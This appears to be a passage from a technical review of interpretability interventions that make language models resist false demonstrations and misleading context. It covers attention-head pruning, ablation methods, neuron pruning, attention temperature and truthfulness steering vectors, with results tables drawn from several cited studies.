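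PH3 can also make a model follow the prompt more often. To do this, it prunes the heads with the lowest values of a second score, computed by hiding "Rome" instead of "France". On capitals, this raised the average share of answers taken from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. On open-domain questions with retrieved passages, pruning 3% of the heads raised three models' share of correct answers by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues report 6.2 points, which matches their results for pruning combined with an instruction to use the passages.

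In the tests of memory use, the statement in the prompt was always false and the model's memory was always right, so a modified model that ignored its context entirely would have scored 100%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

Copying a label from a false demonstration also differs from copying a false statement. The statement about France gives a wrong answer to the question the model has to answer, whereas a mislabelled review is about a different input, so a head has to match the two inputs by class before it can copy the label. Jin and colleagues did not test demonstrations, so the heads PH3 removes may not be the ones that copy false labels.

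### Outside tests of PH3

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested PH3 on six kinds of facts, including book authors and company headquarters. They asked each question with no context, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph of false evidence. The table shows average accuracy before and after pruning, with PH3 using 200 examples to choose the heads.

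| | No false context | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 11.3% → 41.1% | 0.2% → 42.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5% → 80.6% | 25.9% → 82.0% | 0.2% → 54.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 78.7% → 80.7% | 11.0% → 78.1% | 0.4% → 39.2% |

For the two Llama models, these gains are large, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly drops. A single false sentence loses nearly all of its effect, but a false paragraph is still harmful. Gemma-2B's accuracy without false context drops much more, falling from 73.0% to 33.3% on questions about who wrote a book.

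Li and colleagues also found that heads chosen using data on capitals worked for official languages but not for company headquarters. This qualifies Jin and colleagues' claim to have found universal memory and context heads, because they tested transfer only between geographical relations.

A head's effect can even reverse when the type of false context changes. Li and colleagues took the four most influential heads in Gemma-2B under one-sentence conflicts and retested them with false paragraphs. Two of the four had the opposite effect. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 under one-sentence conflicts but lowered it by 0.17 under false paragraphs. A list of heads found with one kind of error may therefore be wrong for another. The effects of removing individual heads also don't add up. Under false paragraphs, removing the three best heads raised the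 target probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing the ten best raised it only to 0.14.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods that change how models use context, tested PH3 on synthetic and realistic data. The synthetic data, CounterFact, consists of single-sentence facts. The realistic data consists of passages from Natural Questions, either unchanged or with the right answer replaced by a wrong one. The table shows how often three models gave the answer stated in the context, before and after pruning attention heads to favour memory.

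| | CounterFact, false statement | Natural Questions, false passage | Natural Questions, right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 56.5% → 4.0% | 43.9% → 39.2% | 52.7% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1% → 38.5% | 41.1% → 17.3% | 44.0% → 19.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4% → 99.5% | 37.6% → 35.4% | 43.0% → 41.4% |

On the synthetic statements, pruning nearly stopped Pythia-6.9B from repeating the false answer. It had no such effect in GPT-2 XL, although it had worked very well in that model on Jin and colleagues' questions about capitals. On Natural Questions, pruning reduced each model's use of false passages about as much as its use of correct ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, use of false passages fell by 23.8 points and use of correct ones by 24.6.

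One would expect this from removing heads that copy an answer whether or not it is true. The two versions of a passage differ only in the answer, so a head that finds and copies the answer will do so in both. The comparison may not show PH3 at its strongest, because the benchmark tunes methods by a general rule that rewards following a relevant passage even when it is false. A stronger setting might further reduce the model's use of false passages, but these results give little reason to think it would preserve the model's use of correct ones.

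### One wrong example among several right ones

In the permuted-label test, every demonstration is wrong and the model often has enough knowledge to do without them. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied a different situation, in which a single demonstration is wrong and the model cannot do the task without the others. They used two tasks:

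- In Operator Induction, a question mark stands for an unknown arithmetic operation. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and then ask for 6 ? 3. Three examples use addition and one uses subtraction, so the expected answer is 9.
- In Fake Word Inference, invented words stand for colours and objects. Three examples might use "zandolex" for purple and one for blue, and the model has to say which colour "zandolex" means.

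The four models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) were prompted to reason step by step before answering. Without demonstrations, they scored 3 to 8% on Fake Word Inference and 32 to 42% on Operator Induction, where guessing among three operations gives about 33%. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82 to 99% across both tasks.

Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when there were seven correct demonstrations for each wrong one. How much it fell depended on the wrong example's position, even though every example is equally informative about the rule.

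The models often adopted the minority rule. In Operator Induction, when the corruption turned a right answer wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operations would match the corrupted one half the time.

Reading an intermediate layer would probably not help on this task. Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from the model's internal state, to detect which operations the demonstrations contained. The probes found both the right and the wrong operation in the early and middle layers. But when the researchers asked for the name of the operation and applied the logit lens, neither had a noticeable probability until the late layers, so there was no earlier point at which the model had settled on the right answer. In the latest layer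 shown for one example, the wrong demonstration lowered the probability of the right operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from 0 to 0.22.

### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues inferred that the corruption acts in two stages, with some heads introducing the wrong rule and later heads giving it too much weight. They used a different score for each stage.

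Vulnerability heads pay a lot of attention to one demonstration and change their output sharply when it is corrupted. Let $A^{(p)}$ be the average attention from a token near the end of the query to the tokens of demonstration $p$. Let $o_{\text{clean}}$ and $o_{\text{corrupt}}$ be the head's output at that token before and after the corruption of demonstration $p$. The vulnerability score is

$$A^{(p)} \times \frac{\|o_{\text{corrupt}} - o_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|o_{\text{clean}}\| + \epsilon},$$

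where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The product is high only if both factors are, which excludes heads that attend to a demonstration without reacting to it. Most high-scoring heads were in the early and middle layers.

Susceptible heads are the ones whose support for the right rule drops most when one demonstration is wrong. To find them, Jiao and colleagues computed how much each head's output directly adds to the score of each operation. Suppose the right rule is addition, and a head adds 2.0 more to "plus" than to "times" when all the demonstrations are right, but only 0.5 more when one of them uses multiplication. Its susceptibility score is the difference, 1.5. The susceptible heads were mostly in the late layers.

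They decided against using activation patching to find susceptible heads because it can misidentify a head's role. Replacing an early head's output with its output from a clean prompt stops the later heads from receiving conflicting information. The answer improves, so the early head appears responsible for resolving the conflict when it only helped to create it.

Finally, they switched off the highest-scoring heads and measured accuracy on Operator Induction with one corrupted demonstration. The table shows the relative change in percent, so a gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 60% to 66%.

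| Model | Heads removed | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Vulnerability | 1.58 | 4.91 | 8.49 |
| | Susceptible | 10.33 | 8.41 | 8.21 |
| | Random | −0.85 | −2.34 | −4.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | Vulnerability | 1.94 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| | Susceptible | 1.58 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| | Random | −0.44 | −2.07 | −4.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Vulnerability | −0.03 | 11.12 | 8.21 |
| | Susceptible | 0.93 | 4.34 | 1.33 |
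| | Random | −0.67 | −2.15 | −4.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vulnerability | 3.89 | 4.63 | 1.97 |
| | Susceptible | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| | Random | −0.93 | −2.56 | −4.92 |

The abstract reports an improvement of over 10%, but only two of the 24 targeted settings reach that level. The average gain across all 24 is 3.9%, and 11 of the gains are within two reported error margins of zero. The best number of heads to remove also differs between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads has no effect, while removing eight produces the largest gain in the table. A user who had to choose the number in advance should expect a gain closer to the average.

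The comparison with random heads is more favourable. Removing ten random heads lowers accuracy by 4 to 5% in every model, while removing ten selected ones never lowers it. The selected heads therefore differ from ordinary ones, even where the net gain is close to zero. The results for random heads also show that switching off heads generally lowers accuracy, so any benefit has to exceed that loss to produce a net gain.

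Some evidence suggests that the two stages are connected. Switching off vulnerability heads reduced the susceptibility scores of the top late heads in Qwen3-4B much more than switching off random heads did. It also lowered the variance in damage across positions of the wrong example by 12 to 23%, depending on the model and the number of heads.

Susceptible heads seem to be less task-specific than vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. When Jiao and colleagues found ten susceptible heads on Fake Word Inference and removed them for Operator Induction, accuracy under corruption rose by an average of 3.8% across the models. Removing the ten heads found on Operator Induction itself raised it by an average of 3.2%, so choosing heads on the other task did not reduce the gain. However, both tasks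 ask the model to infer an arbitrary rule, so this result is weak evidence that the heads would transfer between less similar tasks.

### Stored knowledge or the majority of examples

On sentiment or news topics, an intervention can weaken the influence of every label and leave the model to rely on stored knowledge. In Operator Induction, the meaning of the question mark changes from prompt to prompt, so removing every head that reads the demonstrations would lower accuracy to about a third. A successful intervention has to preserve the influence of the three right examples and reduce that of the wrong one. This is a reason to select heads by how they react to a corrupted example, because a high prefix-matching score alone doesn't distinguish harmful copying from useful copying.

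A remedy that strengthens the influence of the majority of examples would increase errors on permuted labels. If all 40 demonstrations follow the wrong rule, the model needs to rely less on them. The choice of remedy therefore depends on the reliability of the context and the model's own knowledge, both of which Pham Van and Tran's system has to estimate. When a minority of labels is wrong on a task the model already does fairly well, either kind of intervention could help, because the majority of the examples and the model's stored knowledge both support the right answer.

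## Replacing, pruning or down-weighting the parts that copy

Switching heads off can also fail completely, as it did on Liu's prompts in which all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat". The table shows how often six untuned models preferred "dog" to "cat" for descriptions of dogs, compared with a control prompt whose demonstrations include both labels.

| Model | All labels "cat" | Both labels |
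|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Three of these models also scored below 15% on sentiment, temperature and size. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also scored 0% in the reverse case, with all-"dog" labels and descriptions of cats, so a fixed preference for "cat" doesn't explain the collapse. The change can be abrupt, as Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat".

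To find the heads responsible, Liu measured how much the own output of each of Pythia-1B's 128 attention heads favoured "cat" over "dog". Two stood out. Zeroing the heads found this way left the probability of "dog" near zero and lowered accuracy on the control prompt, so these heads seem to promote labels in general, including correct ones.

Activation patching worked much better. For each test input, Liu replaced some of the heads' outputs at the last token with those from the control prompt. Recovery here is the share of the gap in the probability of "dog" that the replacement closes:

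| Heads replaced | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

Recovery above 100% means "dog" became more probable than on the control prompt. Replacing the attention outputs of three whole layers recovered 98.4%, while replacing MLP outputs had almost no effect. Full recovery only returns "dog" to its probability on the control prompt, which averages 0.44.

### Redundancy and self-repair

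Liu concludes that the model has redundant pathways, which compensate when individual heads are missing. This could be because several heads do the same job in parallel. If ten heads each add 1 point to the false label's score and the label leads by 5 points, removing two heads still leaves it ahead by 3. Later components may also change their output in response to the removal, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how one attention layer compensates when another is missing.

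Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads, including those of Pythia-1B, on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside any influence on later components. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the score and the change in the direct effect:

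$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing its contribution lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many late heads in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the score rose after the head's removal.

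Part of this self-repair, possibly 30%, comes from the model's final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less. Suppose the scores of "cat" and "dog" are 10 and 8, and a head that adds 0.5 to "cat" is zeroed. If the divisor falls by about 2%, the scores become $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$ and $8 \times 1.02 = 8.16$. The score of "cat" has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, but its lead over "dog" is 1.53, close to the 1.5 it would be if the divisor had not changed. This kind of self-repair can therefore mislead a researcher who tracks one token's score, but it hardly helps a false label keep its lead, whereas compensation by later heads or MLPs could.

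Liu's results are weaker evidence for redundancy than they seem, because the zeroing and the patching differ in more than one way. Only one of the two heads that stood out for favouring "cat" is among the four in the patching result, and the other is not among the top eight. Unlike zeroing, patching can also remove support for "cat" and add support for "dog" at the same time, because the inserted outputs come from a prompt with "dog" labels to copy.

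This difference matters because of the choice of measure. In a four-animal version of the task, Pythia-1B without demonstrations gave the right animal a probability that rounds to 0.000, but ranked it above the other three 80% of the time. The model apparently gives "dog" a substantial probability only after seeing it used as a label. Zeroing could therefore remove all the copying and still leave the probability of "dog" near zero. A better test would be whether "dog" outranks "cat" after zeroing.

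The same problem affects Liu's finding about nonsense labels. When the demonstrations used labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence that models treat the labels in the prompt as the only possible answers. The result does show that models copy a whole set of labels, so a head that promotes one particular false label can't be the full explanation. But it doesn't show that the nonsense labels suppressed "dog", because in the four-animal version the right answer's probability was already that low without any demonstrations.

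### Why patching is not a usable repair

Patching needs the model's activations on a correct prompt for the same input, and anyone who has that prompt can just use the answer it gives. The method is useful for finding where an error enters, but it can't help a user who has only the false demonstrations.

One way to avoid this might be to record activations on correct prompts in advance and insert their average into later runs. Liu did something similar to check the method, replacing the three layers' outputs with an average over control runs on the other test inputs. Recovery was 108.1%, higher than with activations from the same input.

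The test inputs all described dogs, so this may not be a practical remedy. An average over other inputs contains no information about the current one, so inserting it may just push the answer towards "dog". If so, the model would also answer "dog" when the input describes a cat. This possibility also weakens the result with matched activations, since a general push towards "dog" would raise recovery there too. Ruling it out would require building the average from descriptions of both animals and testing it on both.

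### Zero or average

Mean ablation, a standard form of ablation, replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with its average output over a set of reference prompts. The same average is used on every new prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each token position, from 20,000 samples. Resample ablation, a related method, uses the component's output on one other, randomly chosen prompt.

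Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output, since the normal output may never be near it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example, credited to the researcher Neel Nanda, of a head that mainly adds a constant, such as 100, to the residual stream. Later layers learned during training to work with that constant present. Zeroing the head gives them an input unlike any they received in training, so accuracy can drop even if the head carried no information about the prompt. Replacing the head's output with its average keeps the constant and removes only the variation around it.

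Zeroing also disturbs the final normalisation more than averaging or resampling does. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. Zeroing the head reduced the normalisation's divisor on all of these tokens, averaging reduced it on 98.8% and resampling on 90.7%. For another head, zeroing could raise the score of a token that the head had been promoting.

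The two forms of ablation, zeroing and averaging, often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that matter for the GSM8K mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with averaging, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Removing five random heads reduced performance by about 6%.

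In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) compared two interventions on induction heads in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 words in random order, repeated one of them, and measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed it the first time. Completely blocking the heads' attention reduced this copying in most of the models that did it. The effect was similar but weaker when they replaced each head's attention scores with their mean, which makes the head attend equally to every position and still pass on an average of everything in the prompt.

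For false demonstrations, the choice of reference prompts matters as much as the choice between zero ablation and mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant. If all the reference prompts contain only "cat" labels, the push towards "cat" is constant, and the average preserves the error that the ablation is meant to remove. The reference prompts should therefore contain every label and inputs of every class in equal numbers. The average then favours no label, even if the labels are permuted, because each head's copying is spread evenly over them.

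Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of five heads, which led to a 1.3-point loss on correct prompts. Repeating the experiment with the heads' average outputs on balanced prompts instead of zeros would show how much of that loss comes from zeroing itself.

### Pruning neurons that copy

A smaller unit than a head is the neuron, a single number inside an MLP. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, looked for neurons that make a model repeat an answer from the demonstrations when the new input requires a different one. Their demonstrations are all correct. In their main example, the model has to infer that each number counts the vowels in a word:

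> New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →

The right answer is 3. A wrong answer counts as a copying error if it appears in the demonstrations, as 1 and 2 do here. In three small models (GPT2-Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B), most errors on three tasks involving words and letters were copying errors.

To find the neurons, Ali and colleagues collected vowel-counting prompts on which the model made a copying error and the right answer was not among those shown. For each neuron, they then used integrated gradients, a method that attributes a model's output to its parts. Let $a$ be the neuron's value on a prompt, $P_{\text{shown}}$ the total probability of the answers in the demonstrations, and $P_{\text{true}}$ the probability of the right answer. The attribution is

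$$a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,|P_{\text{shown}} - P_{\text{true}}|}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\alpha a} d\alpha.$$

The method raises the neuron from zero to its actual value, here in 20 steps, and adds up its influence on the gap along the way. When only that neuron changes, the integral equals the gap with the neuron at its actual value minus the gap with it at zero. If the shown answers lead by 0.35 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, the attribution is 0.10. The attribution is therefore a gradient-based estimate of how zeroing the neuron would change the gap.

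Ali and colleagues rescale the attributions on each prompt to run from 0 to 1 and average them over prompts. They prune every neuron whose average reaches a threshold $\sigma$, setting its weights to zero. They choose the threshold by trying pruning rates from 1% to 10% in each layer and keeping the layer and rate that give the best accuracy on further vowel-counting prompts. They use the same pruned model for every other task, so a user needs no labelled data from the target task.

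They tested the method on GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, Llama and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The 18 main tasks were algorithmic (such as finding the next letter), linguistic (such as forming the past tense) or factual (such as naming a country's capital). The averages below are calculated from their results with four demonstrations.

| | GPT2-Small | OPT-350M | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 tasks, before | 49.1% | 43.5% | 55.7% |
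| All 18 tasks, after | 54.5% | 47.2% | 58.7% |
| Gain, algorithmic | 5.1 points | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Gain, linguistic | 10.8 points | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Gain, factual | 1.3 points | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |

Some gains were much larger. With two demonstrations, GPT2-Small's accuracy at finding the next letter rose from 17% to 55%. Losses were rare and small, at most 3 points in these three models with four demonstrations. Factual tasks gained little, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a capital city can't supply it once it stops copying. Pruning the same number of random neurons had little effect on OPT-350M. With one demonstration, its accuracy at converting letters to uppercase was 24% before pruning, 23% after random pruning and 51% after targeted pruning.

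These gains may not carry over to false demonstrations. The selected neurons bias the model toward answers that appear in the prompt over one that doesn't. In a prompt with permuted labels, the right label appears as often as the wrong ones, so weakening all the shown answers gives it no advantage. Ali and colleagues did report gains with Llama-2 and Llama-3 on the sentiment datasets SST-2 and SST-5, where the right label is often among those shown, but those demonstrations were also correct.

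Pruning could even make permuted labels more harmful. Ali and colleagues found that task vectors, which are compact internal representations of the task shown in the demonstrations, led to more accurate answers when extracted from pruned models. If pruning helps a model infer the rule behind its demonstrations, it may also help the model infer a false rule. The method might work better when a prompt contains a single wrong answer among several right ones, because inferring the majority's rule would then give the right answer. Ali and colleagues tested neither case.

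### Turning a head down

One can multiply a head's contribution by a factor $\alpha$ instead of removing the head. An $\alpha$ of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes it, values in between weaken it, and negative values reverse its effect. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) applied this to false statements about capitals, the kind of prompt on which Jin and colleagues tested PH3. Using 200 examples, Yu and colleagues chose one memory head and one context head in Pythia-1.4B and tuned $\alpha$ for each.

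Scaling the heads worked far better for making the model accept the false statement than for making it resist. Without scaling, the model gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time. Reversing the memory head, with $\alpha = -0.7$, changed these shares to 4% and 86%. Turning down the context head or turning up the memory head raised the share of memorised answers by only about 6 percentage points.

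One head may be too few if others also copy the false answer. Jin and colleagues obtained much larger gains by removing about 5% of a model's heads. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick suggest that changing attention alone also has a limited effect because MLPs hold much of the memorised knowledge. Their factors transferred poorly to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts. There, they lowered the shares of both memorised and in-context answers, so more answers were neither.

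One can also scale how much a head attends to a token without changing what it passes on from that token. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) multiplied the largest attention score on the context by 10 in the heads of three selected layers, which made a model answer from the context instead of from memory. A factor below 1 might do the opposite, but the paper only tested increasing attention.

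### Attention temperature

Attention temperature changes how sharply heads concentrate on particular positions. A head gives each earlier position $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The scores here already include the model's usual scaling, so the normal temperature is $\tau = 1$. A higher $\tau$ makes the weights more even. This temperature is separate from the sampling temperature that users set to control how random a model's text is.

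Suppose a head compares a new film review with three demonstrations. The most similar one has a false label and a score of 2. The others have correct labels and scores of 1 and 0.

| $\tau$ | Weight on the false label | Weight on the right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

At a temperature of 3, the two right labels together outweigh the false one. Flattening helps here because most of the labels are right. With consistently permuted labels, it can only reduce the harm. Suppose the model has to classify a positive review after four demonstrations: two positive reviews labelled "Negative", with scores of 2, and two negative reviews labelled "Positive", with scores of 0. The weight on "Negative" falls from 0.88 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.73 at $\tau = 2$ and approaches 0.5 as $\tau$ grows, but never goes below it. At best, the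 head gives nearly equal weight to both labels, so the right one has to come from the rest of the model.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derived the best temperature for a much simpler problem. A model with one attention layer and no MLP sees pairs of inputs and numerical labels, related by a linear rule, and has to predict the label of a new input. The derivation uses an approximation to the softmax. The model's expected squared error then has the form

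$$\frac{A}{\tau^2} - \frac{B}{\tau} + C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the model and the data. If $A$ and $B$ are positive, the error is lowest at $\tau = 2A/B$. For a model trained on standardised data, this is approximately

$$\tau_{\text{best}} \approx v + \frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{u} + v\,d\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the inputs, $u$ the variance of the rule's coefficients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $l$ the length of the context. Noisier labels call for a higher temperature, but less so with more demonstrations. If $u = 1$, raising the noise variance by 10 raises the best temperature by 0.2 when $l$ is 50 and by only 0.02 when $l$ is 500.

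This theory has limited implications for false labels, for two reasons. First, its noise is random with an average of zero, so it cancels out over many examples, whereas permuted labels all support the same wrong rule. Second, dividing the prediction by $\tau$ would give the same error formula, so a higher temperature shrinks the prediction towards zero. This reduces squared error when labels are noisy, but it does not change the prediction's sign, which would be the answer in a two-class task.

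Demir and Doğan also tested Llama2-7B on SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages. They replaced some of the answers in the demonstrations with related but wrong ones, such as "tissues" instead of "cells" for the smallest unit of an organ. They changed the temperature in all layers at once and measured how often the model's output exactly matched the right answer. A suitable temperature improved this score when they kept 60% of the answers wrong and varied the number of demonstrations, and when they used six demonstrations and varied the share of wrong answers. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, as the theory predicts for noise.

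To choose a temperature without trying many, they used a rule that divides the average squared attention score between different positions by the average score of a position with itself. They describe the rule and the experiments with it as preliminary, because they derived it by relaxing the theory's assumptions. The SciQ test is also easier than permuted labels, because the supporting passage for the new question usually contains the answer, and the model can find it there once the wrong demonstrations have less influence. Testing the same temperatures on Halawi and colleagues' permuted prompts would show whether flattening also helps when the right answer has to come from the model's own knowledge.

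## Steering activations toward truthful directions

Activation steering pushes the model towards the right answer instead of weakening the parts that copy. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while the model runs. If the model represents true and false statements differently, a vector that points from false to true might restore a right answer that the demonstrations have overridden.

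Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known method of this kind in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They had found that simple classifiers reading LLaMA-7B's internal state could tell true answers from false ones, with accuracy about 40 points higher than that of the answers the model wrote.

### How the intervention works

The method has six steps:

1. Collect questions with answers marked true or false. Li and colleagues used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which also served as the main test of DoLa.
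2. Run the model on each pair and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
3. For each head, train a linear probe to predict from this output whether the answer is true. Use four fifths of the pairs for training and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.
4. Choose the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes.
5. For each chosen head, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
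6. While the model writes an answer, add a scaled copy of this direction to the head's output at every new token.

Probes could detect truthfulness in only some of the attention heads. Many probes did no better than guessing, while the best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads to steer in LLaMA-7B.

If $x_h$ is the output of head $h$, the last step replaces it with

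$$x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h,$$

where $\theta_h$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all chosen heads, and the user sets it.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, which average (0.5, 0.7) on true answers and (0.2, 0.3) on false ones. The difference is (0.3, 0.4), and dividing it by its length of 0.5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the standard deviation along this direction is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 5, the method adds 5 × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). An output of (0.1, 0.4) then becomes (0.7, 1.2). With $\alpha = 15$, the value Li and colleagues chose, the same output becomes (1.9, 2.8), far beyond the average for either kind of answer.

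The steering vector is the same for every prompt, so one can add it to the model's existing bias terms. Steering then doesn't slow the model down.

The result depends heavily on the direction chosen in step 5. Using the difference between averages raised LLaMA-7B's main TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Using the direction that the probe learned raised it only to 34.8%, and random directions gave 31.2%.

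### The TruthfulQA results

The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. The table gives results without and with steering, in percent. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

| | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| LLaMA-7B with demonstrations | 49.5 → 53.5 | 49.5 → 51.4 | 32.5 → 32.5 |
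| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

These were large gains for 2023, but part of the improvement came from the models giving informative answers less often. The informative share of answers, calculated by dividing the second column by the first, fell from 93% to 84% for Vicuna and from 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B. As Li and colleagues raised $\alpha$, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rose at first and then fell. Steering also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

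The gains in multiple-choice accuracy, which matter most for labels, were smaller. LLaMA-7B gained 0.2 points when the directions came from 5% of the questions and 3.1 points when they came from half. Putting truthful examples from the same 5% into the prompt raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding steering to that prompt did not raise it further.

Steering is of limited use against false demonstrations because someone with enough trusted answers to compute a direction for a task could put those answers in the prompt instead. It is worthwhile only if a direction computed on one task also works on another for which the user has no trusted labels.

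Li and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. Steering with the TruthfulQA directions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. The first two tests were fairly easy, since the model only had to rank the right answer above a false one written by GPT-4.

### What a fixed push can do to labels

TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions that models learn from human text during training, whereas false demonstrations introduce errors through the prompt. No known study directly tests inference-time intervention on prompts with false demonstrations, so its value there can only be inferred.

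The formula uses the same steering vector for every review, so the vector directly changes each label's score by about the same amount each time. It can therefore correct errors on positive reviews while reinforcing errors on negative ones. Suppose flipped labels give "Negative" a 2-point lead on every positive review and "Positive" a 2-point lead on every negative one, so the model is always wrong. If the vector adds 3 points to "Positive" relative to "Negative", "Positive" leads by 1 point on positive reviews and by 5 on negative ones. The model then answers "Positive" every time, and if half the reviews are positive, its accuracy rises from 0% to 50%.

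Changing the size of the constant would not help. Adding any constant preserves the ranking of the reviews, so the calibrated accuracy that Halawi and colleagues use would stay the same. To repair the answers, the vector has to change what later layers compute from each review, for example by making the copying heads attend less to the false labels. Steering might do this, since the chosen heads lie mostly in the early and middle layers, but the TruthfulQA results can't show whether it does. Researchers could test this by running the method on GPT-J with permuted labels and measuring calibrated accuracy.

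### Truth directions can move

Steering also requires the direction to keep its meaning when the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with no text before the question. The margin is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, so it is positive when the probe ranks the true answer higher.

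They then put a short conversation before the questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two questions with false answers follow, and one of the answers places all Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the false answers. The model's own accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Qwen3-14B showed the same reversal. If a steering vector reversed in this way, pushing towards "true" would promote the false answer.

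The opposite-day prompt is the closest match to a prompt with false demonstrations, although it includes an explicit instruction to answer wrongly. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their first probe had not found a truth direction. In ordinary prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those prompts can't separate the two. They therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that holds in both.

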